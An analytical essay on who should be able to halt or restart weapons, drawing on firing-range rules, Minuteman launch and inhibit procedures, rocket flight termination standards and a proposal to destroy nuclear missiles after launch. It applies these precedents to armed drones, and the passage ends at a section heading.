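Firing ranges let a single person stop everyone. The *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief*, from the marksmanship center at West Point, the US Army's academy, tells shooters that anyone who sees an unsafe act can call "cease-fire". Everyone then takes their finger off the trigger, puts the weapon on safe and waits for instructions, without first having to establish that the caller is right.

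A private can halt a colonel's exercise but cannot restart it, because the usual Army rule is that firing resumes only when the officer in charge directs it.

The rule suits a range because an unnecessary halt wastes only a few minutes and nobody is shooting back. Neither is true in battle. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025), the regulation for American military ranges, is only advisory for deployed units in combat.

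The rule also works badly in large groups. If each person has a 1 percent chance of calling a needless halt, a group of 20 will have at least one on 18 percent of occasions, and a group of 100 on 63 percent. A shooting class can tolerate that, but if any one of an army's hundred drone operators could ground the whole force, needless halts would keep it grounded much of the time.

### Minuteman crews can launch or inhibit

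The Minuteman III is the US land-based nuclear missile. A squadron keeps 50 of them in unstaffed silos and controls them from five underground launch centers, each with a crew of two. Each center is normally responsible for ten missiles but can command all 50.

A missile launch needs votes from two crews, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. The second vote can also come from an airborne command center. To cast a vote from a launch center, its two officers authenticate the order, unlock the missiles, and then turn a key and three switches at the same moment. On older consoles the keys were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to *Launching Missiles* from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force.

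Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, writes that any single launch center or the airborne system can try to prevent a launch by sending an "inhibit" command, and that Air Force software rules make inhibiting a launch far easier than enabling one. He was answering the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had claimed that no system existed to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch.

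The daily checks reflect the same preference. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes how crews test the inhibit command with the real code but test the unlocking mechanism with a dummy code, so that an error cannot arm the missile. The inhibit test has limits because a missile whose guidance set has failed will not process the command, though such a missile is hardly ready to launch either.

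The time available to inhibit a launch depends on the number of launch votes. Two votes start an automatic sequence that takes less than a minute, unless the war plan includes a delay. A single vote, a backup for a war in which the other launch centers have been destroyed, launches the missile only after a wait. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, put that wait at "30 minutes or so" in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, though this is his figure rather than the Air Force's.

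Accounts differ on what a single inhibit command does. Blair describes crews canceling a launch. Another former officer has said that the first inhibit only delays the launch and that a second, from a different center, ends it. Wiese adds that several centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. This protects against a false stop by a crew that loses its nerve or changes its mind. Minuteman is therefore a weaker precedent for the one-person stop than it first appears, because one crew can obstruct a rogue crew but cannot veto the rest of the squadron.

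The votes also decide only whether the crews carry out an order. Blair (2020) stresses in *Loose cannons* that the president alone decides to launch and that nobody can overrule the decision, so requiring two keys does not protect against a president who is wrong. An automated force could have the same gap if three officers had to confirm that an attack order was genuine but none could refuse it.

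### When all the crews lose contact at once

If one crew went rogue, four others could try to inhibit the launch. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all four would fail would be one in 10,000.

On October 23, 2010, a fault disrupted communications for about 45 minutes between the launch centers and all 50 missiles of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Blair argued in Time that the crews could neither detect nor cancel an unauthorized launch during that period, which was longer than the missiles' half-hour wait. Security teams could have inserted safety pins by hand, but he thought they could not have reached every silo in time.

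The Air Force disagreed. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), a spokesman said the public was never in danger. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews had other safety and command systems throughout, and that they moved control of all 50 missiles to one center. He also said similar faults had occurred at two other bases in the late 1990s.

The Air Force was probably right about the danger that day, since a launch would also have required a rogue crew or an intruder with the right codes at the same time. But Blair's case shows that one fault can simultaneously affect everyone with the authority to halt.

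Aircraft provide a partly separate backup because they can send an inhibit command by radio. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* notes that their crews receive no status reports from the silos, so they might be able to stop a launch without knowing that one was under way. The missiles also restrict commands from aircraft until the ground crews allow them or lose contact. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* describes a prompt that ground crews must answer every six hours. If they do not reply within ten minutes, the missiles start monitoring for commands from aircraft.

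A force that requires two approvals has only one real check if the second person is asleep or signs whatever the first one signs. Blair (2015) recalls that Minuteman crews used to sleep on duty, breaking the rule that two people must watch each other. He also says that until 1977 the unlock code in the launch centers was eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. An official history he quotes confirms that the Air Force changed the equipment that year to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept".

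### Bombers that turn back unless told to go

In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, adopted a stop that needed no approvals. Its bombers could take off on warning of an attack and fly toward the Soviet Union, but they had to turn back at a set point unless they received an authenticated "go code". The command called this "fail-safe" and later "positive control". The missile force now uses "positive control" to mean instead the ability to launch when the president orders it.

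Under the bomber rule, crews went home unless they received a go code, so they would turn back if their radio broke or the president was dead and could not give the order. A wrongful attack required a false go code or a crew that broke the rule. But the rule also increased the risk of false stops. An enemy who blocked the go code could have sent the bombers home in the middle of a war, so the United States needed several ways to transmit it.

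Even with the rule, the flights carried risk, because an opponent cannot see that an approaching aircraft is programmed, or its crew instructed, to turn around. In 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about US bombers flying toward its borders.

In Blair's timeline for a US response to a Russian attack, missiles leave their silos 22 to 27 minutes after the Russian launch, while bombers based in the United States begin firing after 8 to 12 hours. That leaves hours to call off the bombers, but nobody can recall a missile once it has left its silo. The physicist Sherman Frankel, who studied how to destroy missiles in flight, argued that the same people should hold the authority to launch missiles and the authority to destroy them.

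A small drone could follow the bomber rule if it had a receiver. On an eight-minute flight with a turn-back point halfway, a commander would have about four minutes to confirm the attack. That might be enough time to check whether civilians had arrived, but jamming anywhere on the first half of the route would make the drone turn back.

### Where a wrongful pause is the worse mistake

The case for requiring fewer approvals to stop than to start is weakest when the force is defending something. A drone flying at 180 km/h, roughly the speed of the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, covers 3 km in a minute. A one-minute halt could therefore let it cross the entire range of a short-range gun. If the drone then kills people, those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from a wrongful attack, and lifting the halt can't undo the mistake.

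The Patriot accidents of 2003 showed that defensive weapons still need a way to halt them. But halting one launcher that is tracking a friendly aircraft is much safer than halting every launcher around a city, so the two decisions do not need the same approval rule.

A stop can also strand troops who depend on the force. On the eve of the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, President Kennedy canceled a second air strike on Cuban airfields. About 1,400 CIA-backed exiles still went ashore. Cuban aircraft sank two of their supply ships, and most of the exiles ended up in prison. The strike might not have saved such a weak plan, but the men on the beach had to keep fighting without it. An official who halts armed drones during a retreat could leave soldiers halfway across a bridge without cover, and might not know they were there.

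Officials may also use a stop to get their way on something else. From 1652, for example, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel its legislation by objecting, and neighboring powers paid deputies to do so. Poland abolished this veto in 1791, four years before Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing up the country.

A coalition partner who opposes a war could treat a military stop the same way, and an insider could use it for sabotage. The 1 percent in the example is an error rate, so it is a poor guide to the risk from someone who wants the force to fail. Even with only honest errors at that rate, if any one of three officials can stop the force and each makes one decision a day, the chance of at least one false stop in a month is about 60 percent.

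### Limiting a stop in time and area

One reply is to limit how long and how widely one person can halt the force. An official acting alone could halt it for 15 minutes in one district, and a second official would have to agree to anything longer or wider. In the example, wrongful short pauses would still happen 3 percent of the time, but wrongful long ones would happen only 0.03 percent of the time.

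The weakness is that if the first official was right and nobody can reach a second one before the time runs out, the force resumes the attack with the problem unsolved. After the first 15 minutes, the chance of a failed stop goes back up to 2.8 percent.

Minuteman crews once faced a similar deadline. If an alarm showed that a missile had met about half the launch conditions, crews were to start a calibration, according to a 1962 manual, which would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and 40 minutes. Blair says that after this the Air Force could do little except park a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

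A stop could instead last until someone lifts it. That is safer for attack drones, but it makes obstruction easier. If two of three officials must agree to lift a stop and the one who ordered it refuses, both of the others have to be available. If each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, they would be unable to lift it 19 percent of the time. With a time limit, the obstructive official could order another stop every 15 minutes, so the rules would also need to limit repeated stops that cite the same reason.

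### Exempting self-defense

A stop rule could let a halted force keep the right to defend itself, using the exemption for such defenses in the House bill on autonomous weapons.

Deciding what counts as defense is difficult. US rules of engagement generally let a unit respond to "hostile intent" as well as to an attack. People find intent hard to judge, and a machine that treats every approaching truck as a threat could keep fighting throughout a ceasefire. A narrower exemption would let the machine fire only at munitions already heading for the place it protects.

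Even that leaves a risk to friendly aircraft, as it did with the Patriots. An operator beside the gun should be able to switch off its exemption when a friendly aircraft approaches.

### Who can restart the force

The rules for restarting can be stricter than the rules for stopping, as they are on a firing range. The person who called the halt may have seen something that nobody else did. Civilians may also have returned to the area during the pause, and the machines may not be in the state their operators expect.

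The second Patriot accident shows how a restart can go wrong. According to the military analyst Paul Scharre, the battery's launchers were on standby as a precaution after the first accident. When a false missile track appeared, the crew was ordered to bring the launchers to "ready". Because the system was set to fire automatically, readying the launchers caused it to fire interceptors at a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. A restart procedure should therefore require someone to check what the weapon will do as soon as it comes back on.

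A stricter restart rule is of little use if the old permission to attack still works. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) examines what would happen after a limited US nuclear strike. The president might have also sent crews the codes for follow-up strikes, or a universal code that unlocks everything. If he then ruled out further attacks, the crews would still have the codes. Replacing them often takes a full day at a missile base, and submarines may first need days or weeks to return to port. In the meantime, two votes would be enough to launch in a squadron of 50 missiles. A stand-down for an automated force would need to cancel the stored attack orders, since a machine that has only stopped moving may still have its target list.

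A strict restart rule is also dangerous for a defensive force, which could be waiting for a second signature when the next raid arrives. Different forces therefore need different rules. With three holders, a government might choose something like this:

| Force | Who may stop it | When the stop ends | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones near civilians | Any one of the three | When others lift it | Two of the three, once they know why it stopped |
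| Air defense during a raid | The operator for one gun; two of the three for a whole area | After a few minutes, unless renewed | The battery commander, at any time |
| Any force under a ceasefire | Any one of the three, if it breaks the truce | When the government lifts it | The head of government and one other official |

The air-defense rule is the riskiest, because a gun could resume firing when its halt expires without anyone deciding that it should. A friendly jet might still be overhead. The operator should be able to renew a single gun's halt as often as necessary without anyone else's approval, which is tolerable as long as the neighboring guns keep working.

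## How rocket ranges stop a missile in flight

Rules about who may halt or restart a force depend on the machines receiving the order and carrying it out. Rocket ranges, which are areas of land, sea and air that governments clear for launches and weapons tests, have worked on making this reliable since the 1950s. Large rockets that fly from American ranges carry a flight termination system, which is separate from the vehicle's own controls and ends its flight on command or automatically.

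The main US ranges share one set of rules for building these systems, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319-25, 2025). It covers rockets, missiles and uncrewed aircraft, such as old jets converted into flying targets, which makes it relevant to armed drones. Operational nuclear missiles carry no such system, but the Air Force adds one when it test-fires them.

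### From the tracking radar to the charge

Radars follow the rocket from liftoff, and the rocket radios back its position and the state of its equipment. A computer uses these data to continually calculate where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped at that moment. Before launch, analysts map boundaries, called destruct lines, around the places debris must not reach.

A range safety officer watches the rocket's predicted landing point and ends the flight if that point is about to cross a boundary set by the range. The officer can decide quickly because the range already weighed the value of the mission when it set the boundary, so the officer does not have to. In August 1998, a short circuit disabled a Titan IV rocket's guidance computer about 40 seconds after launch from Cape Canaveral, and the destruct command went out at 45 seconds, according to O'Callaghan's survey of such cases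 in the magazine Aerospace America. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically needs three to five seconds to decide.

The officer's console then sends two coded radio commands, "arm" and "terminate". The receiver on the rocket ignores "terminate" unless it has already accepted "arm", which makes it unlikely that one stray signal will destroy the vehicle. A safe-and-arm device between the receiver and the explosives blocks the explosive path or cuts the firing circuit until someone arms it. Crews normally arm the termination system before they arm the rocket's ignition, so the rocket cannot leave the pad without a working way to stop it. In flight, the system may disarm itself only when at least two separate conditions, such as altitude and empty fuel tanks, show that the stage can no longer reach a populated area.

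The method of termination depends on the vehicle. On a liquid-fueled rocket, the officer can shut down the engines first, and explosive charges then cut open the tanks and scatter the propellant. The officer cannot shut down a burning solid-fuel motor, so the charges split its casing, which releases the pressure and ends the thrust. For aircraft, the standard suggests that setting the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls may be better than using explosives. Termination is the most drastic kind of stop, and in every case it must be irrevocable once it starts.

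Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and its effect. A rocket moving at 2 km per second covers half a kilometer in that time, but it covers 6 to 10 km while the officer is deciding. The analysts have to place the destruct lines far enough from towns to allow for both distances.

Officers sometimes have good reason to hesitate. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over just after liftoff from Xichang. It carried a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that the Chinese chose not to use it because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the pad. The rocket crashed close to a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggested hundreds.

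### Independence, written into the hardware

The provisions of RCC 319-25 that matter most for armed machines concern independence, both from the vehicle and from the people who own it:

- No single failure may disable the system during the part of the flight for which range safety is responsible. In practice this means two receivers, two sets of cables and two batteries, mounted as far apart as possible.
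- The system's main power must not come from the vehicle, and a failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not stop it from working.
- On remotely piloted aircraft and full-size targets that have an autopilot, the separate termination link has priority over the ordinary control link, which must not be able to override it.
- The software may have no hidden features or "backdoor" capabilities. An independent team must check it before production and again after any change.
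- Range safety staff operate the consoles and control the keys. The vehicle's owner may not activate the system unless they approve.

A passive part such as an antenna, however, does not need a duplicate, and the ranges decide case by case whether small vehicles can do with less. Owners can also negotiate which requirements apply to them or ask for a waiver, but the range makes the final decision.

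DoD Directive 3000.09 calls for clear procedures to switch a weapon off. RCC 319-25 goes further by specifying which organization's staff operate the switch and whose signal takes priority if two conflict.

The main requirement is a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run the whole system 2,995 times in a row without a failure, because that is the smallest *n* for which 0.999^*n* is no more than 0.05. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so the Range Commanders Council treats the requirement as met if the builder follows the design rules, passes the component tests and checks the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore a prediction about well-built equipment, and nobody has measured it as a success rate.

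It also covers only the equipment on the vehicle. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, used to set the same figure for the transmitters and consoles on the ground (*Command control system requirements*, 2008). If the vehicle and ground equipment each only just met the standard and failed independently, the chance of a command getting through would be 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8 percent. About one command in 500 could fail, not counting the officer's own mistakes.

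### Keeping strangers off the command link

On the older type of receiver, each command is a combination of audio tones on a radio carrier. The standard lists the usual combinations, so they are not secret. Much of the protection against false commands comes from transmitter power. The receiver tends to lock on to the stronger of two signals on the same frequency, an effect called capture. The range therefore transmits a powerful carrier throughout the flight, which an intruder would have to overpower.

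In 95 percent of directions around the vehicle, the range's signal must be at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, which is about 16 times the power. The receiver must also reject any interfering signal with less than 80 percent of the genuine signal's power. An intruder much closer to the vehicle than the range is could still reach the receiver with a stronger signal, because radio signals weaken quickly with distance.

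The system is most vulnerable when a rocket flies out of reach of one transmitter and the range switches to the next. If the carrier signal disappears for too long, an unauthorized transmitter could capture the receiver. The FAA rule required the gap to be too short for this to happen. It set no limit in seconds, presumably because the safe gap depends on the equipment. The rule also required the chance of sending an unintended command during a flight to be below one in 10 million.

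The FAA removed that rule from the federal code on March 10, 2026, along with the rest of its older launch regulations, which it keeps on its *Legacy Regulations* page. All licenses now come under a newer regulation, Part 450, which gives companies more ways to show that they comply (FAA, 2026). Any operator with a command link still has to solve the same radio problem.

Enhanced flight termination receivers protect better against forgery because they accept digital messages encrypted with a secret key. An intruder with a strong transmitter but no key can't compose a valid command. An earlier secure design, the high-alphabet receiver, checked for a long secret sequence of tones. The 2025 edition of RCC 319 deleted the sections on that design.

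Encryption does not stop jamming. The enhanced receiver has to keep working through interference about a billion times stronger than the weakest signal it must handle, but the test interference comes in bursts of about one millisecond, 100 times a second, and leaves the channel clear almost 90 percent of the time. This resembles accidental interference from a radar on the same frequency, whereas an enemy trying to block a stop order would have no reason to leave gaps between bursts.

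### When the vehicle judges its own limits

An autonomous flight termination system works without the command link. The range and the launch company load the boundaries into a computer on the rocket before the flight, and the computer ends the flight if the rocket crosses them, behaves erratically or starts to break up.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew from Cape Canaveral with an automated flight termination system in 2017. Wayne Monteith, who oversaw the launch for the Air Force, told O'Callaghan that it was "very tense" to have no human finger over the button. A notice on the website of Space Launch Delta 30, the Space Force unit that runs the California range, required companies launching into space from either of the two main US ranges to switch to these systems by October 1, 2025.

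One reason for the change is that the computer decides in milliseconds. It also keeps working after the rocket has passed over the horizon, where ground antennas can't reach it. Another reason is setup time. A retired Air Force colonel told O'Callaghan that the ground equipment often took 72 hours to set up for a different rocket.

Without a command link, an enemy has no command to forge or jam, but navigation becomes the weak point. RCC 319-25 requires at least two independent sources of position data, with no gap longer than three seconds, and a hidden fault in one source must not be able to feed the computer false positions. Satellite navigation can easily be one of those sources on a range. Near the Ukrainian front, jamming often blocks satellite signals for far longer than three seconds, so a drone would need two other sources of position data.

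Autonomous termination works best when people can define the conditions for stopping in advance. An army could program a drone to end its flight if it leaves a boundary set on a map. That would need no antenna, so it could have worked even on the Zaporizhzhia drones. But it probably would not have saved the three people who died there, because the apartment building may well have been inside any boundary wide enough to allow the attack on the gas station. A boundary loaded before launch also cannot account for a truce signed during the flight.

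### Fail-safe for the people below

In March 2023 NASA warned engineers who were adapting commercial termination systems for rockets with crews. It called such a system "fail-destruct", as opposed to fail-safe, because an accidental firing would destroy the rocket, possibly before the crew's escape system could work. The warning covered termination systems whether an officer or an onboard computer makes the decision.

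RCC 319-25 uses "fail-safe" for a function that destroys the vehicle when its termination system loses power or the command link is lost. An early explosion over the sea is the less dangerous outcome for a family living under the flight path, but the worst one for an astronaut on board. For an armed drone, the safer response to a lost signal depends on whether it is over a field or a street at the time.

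NASA also notes that adding a second termination circuit makes a failed stop less likely but an accidental one more likely. Suppose each of two independent circuits has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of firing by mistake. The chance that both fail when needed is one in a million. But either circuit can destroy the rocket, so the chance of an accidental firing rises to about one in 500. The same arithmetic applies when any one official can stop the force.

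NASA's remedy is to put more safeguards inside each circuit, so that a circuit on a crewed rocket can withstand any two faults without firing. If that takes three safeguards, and each fails independently one time in 100, all three will fail together one time in a million.

The ranges are less strict about accidental destruction that hurts nobody. The Range Commanders Council allows a design in which a single fault can destroy the vehicle if analysis shows that people and protected property are safe and the owner formally accepts the risk to the mission. To reduce false stops, it also lets engineers connect two receivers so that neither destroys the vehicle over a lost signal while the other still receives the range's signal. A single broken receiver then does no harm, but jamming both would still destroy the vehicle.

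In May 2017 a false stop ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, a small rocket launched from New Zealand. Four minutes after liftoff, at an altitude of 224 km, the range lost contact with the rocket, and a safety officer terminated the flight, destroying it. Rocket Lab later traced the lost data to a programming error in ground equipment. The officer could not have known that and could not rule out that the rocket had become dangerous, so ending the flight was the right decision on the information available.

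### Snark and Starship

The Snark was an American jet-powered cruise missile, about 20 meters long, built to carry a nuclear warhead roughly 10,000 km. On December 5, 1956, the Air Force launched one from Cape Canaveral on a test flight. It strayed off course, and range staff sent the destruct command, but the missile kept flying southeast until trackers lost it. A farmer in Brazil found the wreckage in the early 1980s, more than 4,000 km from the launch pad.

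It is not clear which part of the chain failed. On a modern range, the vehicle transmits the receiver's signal strength, the battery voltage and the state of the arming device throughout the flight, so the staff would have a good chance of noticing a dead receiver before they needed it. The missile's endurance made the failure much worse. Most rockets burn out within minutes, which limits how far they can travel if the stop command fails. The Snark flew at about 1,000 km/h and could stay up for about ten hours. Armed drones that circle for hours are closer to the Snark than to most rockets in this respect.

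On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, from Boca Chica, Texas, on its first flight with its booster. Several engines failed, the two stages did not separate, and the rocket began to tumble. The FAA (2023) confirmed in a letter to SpaceX that the onboard safety system issued a destruct command and that the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay".

The letter gives no figure for the delay. MyRGV (2023), a Texas news site, reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, put it at roughly 40 seconds and called that "way too long". That is about 160 times the quarter of a second that most US ranges accept. The whole flight lasted 3 minutes and 59 seconds.

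The decision and the command had both worked. SpaceX said every detonator fired as expected, yet the tanks held. Musk thought the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord, and he suggested that thicker air at lower altitude had helped break the rocket up. Charlie Garcia, an outside engineer who went through the video frame by frame, also suspected the charge was too weak for a vehicle so large. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. The same failure just after liftoff, with the rocket heading toward spectators, could have killed many people.

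The FAA closed its investigation in September 2023 with 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX said it had strengthened and requalified the system, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Closes Starship Accident Probe, Orders 63 Remediations*. In 2026, SpaceX deliberately set off the system on a booster at the end of Starship's fifteenth test flight, after a controlled descent over the Gulf, which is a much better test than checking that the detonators fire.

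An army could easily repeat the Starship mistake. If a headquarters sends a halt to 500 drones and all 500 receivers acknowledge it, the screen will show complete success. But some of the drones may still be flying toward their targets because their motor controllers did not respond to the receivers, so someone has to watch what the drones do after the order.

### What armed forces could copy

The best idea to take from the ranges is a stop circuit that does not run through the weapon's main computer. A small receiver with its own battery and antenna could cut the motor and disable the fuze even when the targeting software is faulty. One such circuit could serve both companies' piloting software on the Air Force jet that can switch between the two. It would also make frequent updates safer. Developers could change the targeting program every week without requalifying the stop circuit, as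 long as the changes did not affect it.

Small drones can't carry two of every component, so the arrangement for remotely piloted aircraft in RCC 319-25 looks more practical for them. It uses one independent termination link as the main route and the ordinary control link as the backup. The protection a weapon needs could also depend on the damage it might do. Under the FAA's launch rules, the consequences of a foreseeable failure already determine which design standard a safety system must meet, according to a draft circular (FAA, 2025).

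Testing should be easier for an army than for a rocket company, because drones are cheap and numerous. If 59 drones picked at random from a large batch all stop when ordered, the army can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the batch would stop under the same conditions. To be equally confident that at least 99 percent would stop, it has to test 299 drones without a failure. The test has to include jamming, because otherwise it shows only that the stop works in peacetime.

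Range practice also helps answer commanders who object that a safety officer would interfere with a battle. The officer at the console is separate from the vehicle's owner, but both answer to the range commander, who has final authority over safety. An armed force could likewise give the power to halt its machines to a separate officer within its own chain of command. The range officer also acts on limits that everyone knew before launch, much like an officer who may halt a machine only for listed reasons.

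Much of the rest depends on conditions that do not exist in war. Before a launch, the range clears the area where debris is likely to fall. Nobody clears a city under attack, so destroying the machine to stop it is often the wrong choice there, and a controlled landing may be safer. The range also has a reserved frequency, a clear line of sight and no one jamming its signal. A powerful transmitter that stays on throughout a battle would attract missiles that home in on radio emissions.

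A range safety team usually watches one vehicle. If an army had 10,000 drones in the air and each met the 0.999 reliability standard, it could still expect about ten to fail to respond to a halt command, in addition to any that jamming had cut off.

Ranges can also refuse to launch. If the termination receiver isn't working during the countdown, the rocket stays on the pad until someone fixes the receiver, and the delay costs money. But a commander whose position is about to fall will be tempted to launch a drone even if its stop receiver isn't working.

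## The dispute over destroying nuclear missiles after launch

The Air Force puts a destruct system on the Minuteman III missiles it test-fires, but not on the nuclear-armed ones in silos. If an armed missile launched by accident, nobody could stop it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Air Force picks four missiles a year at random from the same stockpile for these tests. The equipment therefore evidently fits the armed missiles, and the dispute is mostly about whether an enemy could get control of it.

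### Why Strategic Air Command refused

The usual explanation comes from General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964. He said that any means of recalling a missile or blowing it up would also let "knowledge agents", or well-informed spies, turn it into a dud. The command refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight. Both accounts come from Eric Schlosser's 2013 history *Command and Control*, as quoted in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024).

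Documents from the period confirm that the Air Force knew it could not recall its missiles, but they contain much less evidence about why. In 1958 the Air Force chief of staff warned the Joint Chiefs that future radars would produce false alarms and that missiles launched in response "could not be turned back", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. He wanted to send bombers instead because they could be recalled.

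Three years later a committee under the engineer James Fletcher studied how to prevent an accidental or unauthorized Minuteman launch. The summary volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) recommends a system that keeps every missile disabled until an enabling order arrives over a separate network. It also proposes decoders that erase their codes when someone opens the equipment, and a barrier that keeps the two launch officers from seeing each other. All the legible recommendations are for safeguards that act before launch. Censors removed one item, so the committee may also have considered a destruct mechanism.

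Schlosser's account of the refusal is plausible, but little public evidence supports it. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) reproduces a sample of his documents, on subjects from war plans to accidents, but none concerns the refusal.

### The promise of 1971

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Agreement. Article 2 requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The country that owns the weapon must make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

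In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) found it remarkable that the United States had signed this agreement and then deployed nothing that could destroy a missile in flight. He searched the archives of the Air Force and several defense contractors and questioned former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, had written in 1980 that the agreement created an international obligation to make every feasible effort.

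The duty to make every effort is a weaker legal argument for building a destruct system than Frankel suggests. It does not clearly require a government to create new means, and the article also covers accidents such as a bomb lost in an aircraft crash, where a government can do a great deal with what it already has. The American position is still politically awkward, because both governments promised to try to destroy a stray weapon and the American government then kept missiles it had no way to destroy after launch.

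### Frankel's design

Frankel named his system the "destructive action link" after the permissive action links that lock many nuclear weapons until someone enters a code. It would work in five steps.

Early-warning satellites already detect launches by the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars or sensors at the missile field could confirm them. A cruise missile gives off too little heat for this, so it would carry a small transmitter to report its launch. The transmitter could delay its signal long enough to avoid revealing where the missile was launched.

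**Decide.** The people who may order a launch would establish whether anyone had ordered this one.

Each missile would hold a random number, and a control center would have a copy. To destroy the missile, the center would send the number through relay satellites, and the missile's destruct mechanism would act only if the two numbers matched. Frankel calculated that a satellite in geosynchronous orbit would need about 12 watts to send 50 different codes six times each within ten minutes. His calculation allows for natural noise and equipment losses but not for jamming. Jamming is less of a concern here than for most stop orders, because the country the missile is heading for would want the signal to get through.

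Frankel wanted to destroy most missiles, or the re-entry vehicles that carry their warheads, in mid-course, when they are high above the Earth and near the top of their path. He chose this stage because the engines burn for only about five minutes, which may be too short to detect a launch, check it and reach a decision.

To prove the missile's destruction, the owner would send the threatened country the missile's position, time and trajectory over an automatic hotline, so that that country's radars and satellites could watch it being destroyed.

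The need for proof shaped the rest of the design. Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheapest and simplest, but the threatened country would still see an object falling toward it and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but a dishonest government could stage one and leave the warhead intact. Frankel suggested setting off the warhead itself at very low yield, because X-ray detectors in orbit could confirm a nuclear explosion. He did not discuss the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space, which would be a serious obstacle.

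On receiving the code, a cruise missile could disarm its warhead rather than destroy itself, then turn toward an empty stretch of ocean, climb high enough for radar to detect it and switch on a beacon. An armed drone could follow the same procedure, and the people it had been approaching could see that it was leaving.

### Guessing the code and stealing it

A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepts 100 tries, an enemy guessing at random has about a 1 in 43 million chance of finding the code. Frankel wrote only that the chance would be much less than one in a million. Even if the enemy made 100 guesses at each of 400 missiles with different codes, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 107,000.

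Frankel limited the number of tries because he thought a computer could broadcast all four billion codes within seconds. Even without the limit, the receiver in his power calculation, which ran at 160 bits per second, would have taken about 27 years to receive them all. The limit also means that a saboteur could block the genuine code by using up the permitted tries on wrong ones.

The odds of guessing the code do not address Power's objection, because he was worried about informed agents, who might steal the code rather than guess it.

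The codes would be most exposed when they moved between the missile and the control center, which would happen whenever the military made one of its regular code changes to limit the damage from spying. Frankel's solution was a secret key, another random number held at both ends. The sender compares the code with the key bit by bit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. With the code 011010 and the key 110110, the result is 010011. The control center compares this result with its own copy of the key in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, provided that nobody uses the same key twice.

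He proposed guarding against spies inside the system by storing groups of codes at separate, protected sites, so that a thief at one site could affect only part of the force. The military could also split each code into *m* parts, any *n* of which could rebuild it. Suppose five sites each hold one part and any three parts are enough. If a spy has a 1 percent chance of success at each site, independently, the chance of stealing enough parts is about 1 in 100,000. If each site independently has a 10 percent chance of being out of contact when the president needs it, the chance that the president cannot assemble the code is about 0.9 percent. Splitting the code therefore makes both false stops and failed stops less likely than keeping the whole code at one such site.

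The weak point is the assumption that each theft would be independent of the others. A technician who helps generate the codes, or who services the equipment at all five sites, could steal everything at once. Frankel conceded that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage.

### A code that switches the destruct mechanism off

McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel proposed a disable code. Once the government had irrevocably decided to attack, it could send this code to permanently block the destruct mechanism. Nobody could turn the mechanism back on by radio, so a spy with a complete set of destruct codes could no longer use them.

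The destruct mechanism would stay active in peacetime and in a crisis, because an unauthorized launch is the main danger then. Frankel also suggested that senior leaders keep the disable codes even if they passed the launch codes down to commanders, so they could still destroy a missile that someone at a lower level fired because of a misunderstanding.

This is the best part of his reply to Strategic Air Command, but it leaves some risk. The disable code has to reach the missiles, so an enemy who had already destroyed the transmitters could exploit a destruct mechanism that was still active. The code is also worth stealing, because a rogue officer who had it could launch a missile and then prevent anyone from stopping it.

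Armies should be wary of fielding drones whose stop mechanism can be permanently switched off. Nuclear planners could accept this for missiles because they expected to need them once, in a war that might be over in hours. A drone war can last for years and end in a ceasefire, and a force that has permanently lost its stop mechanism cannot obey the order to stand down.

### Why the launcher would hold the destruct power

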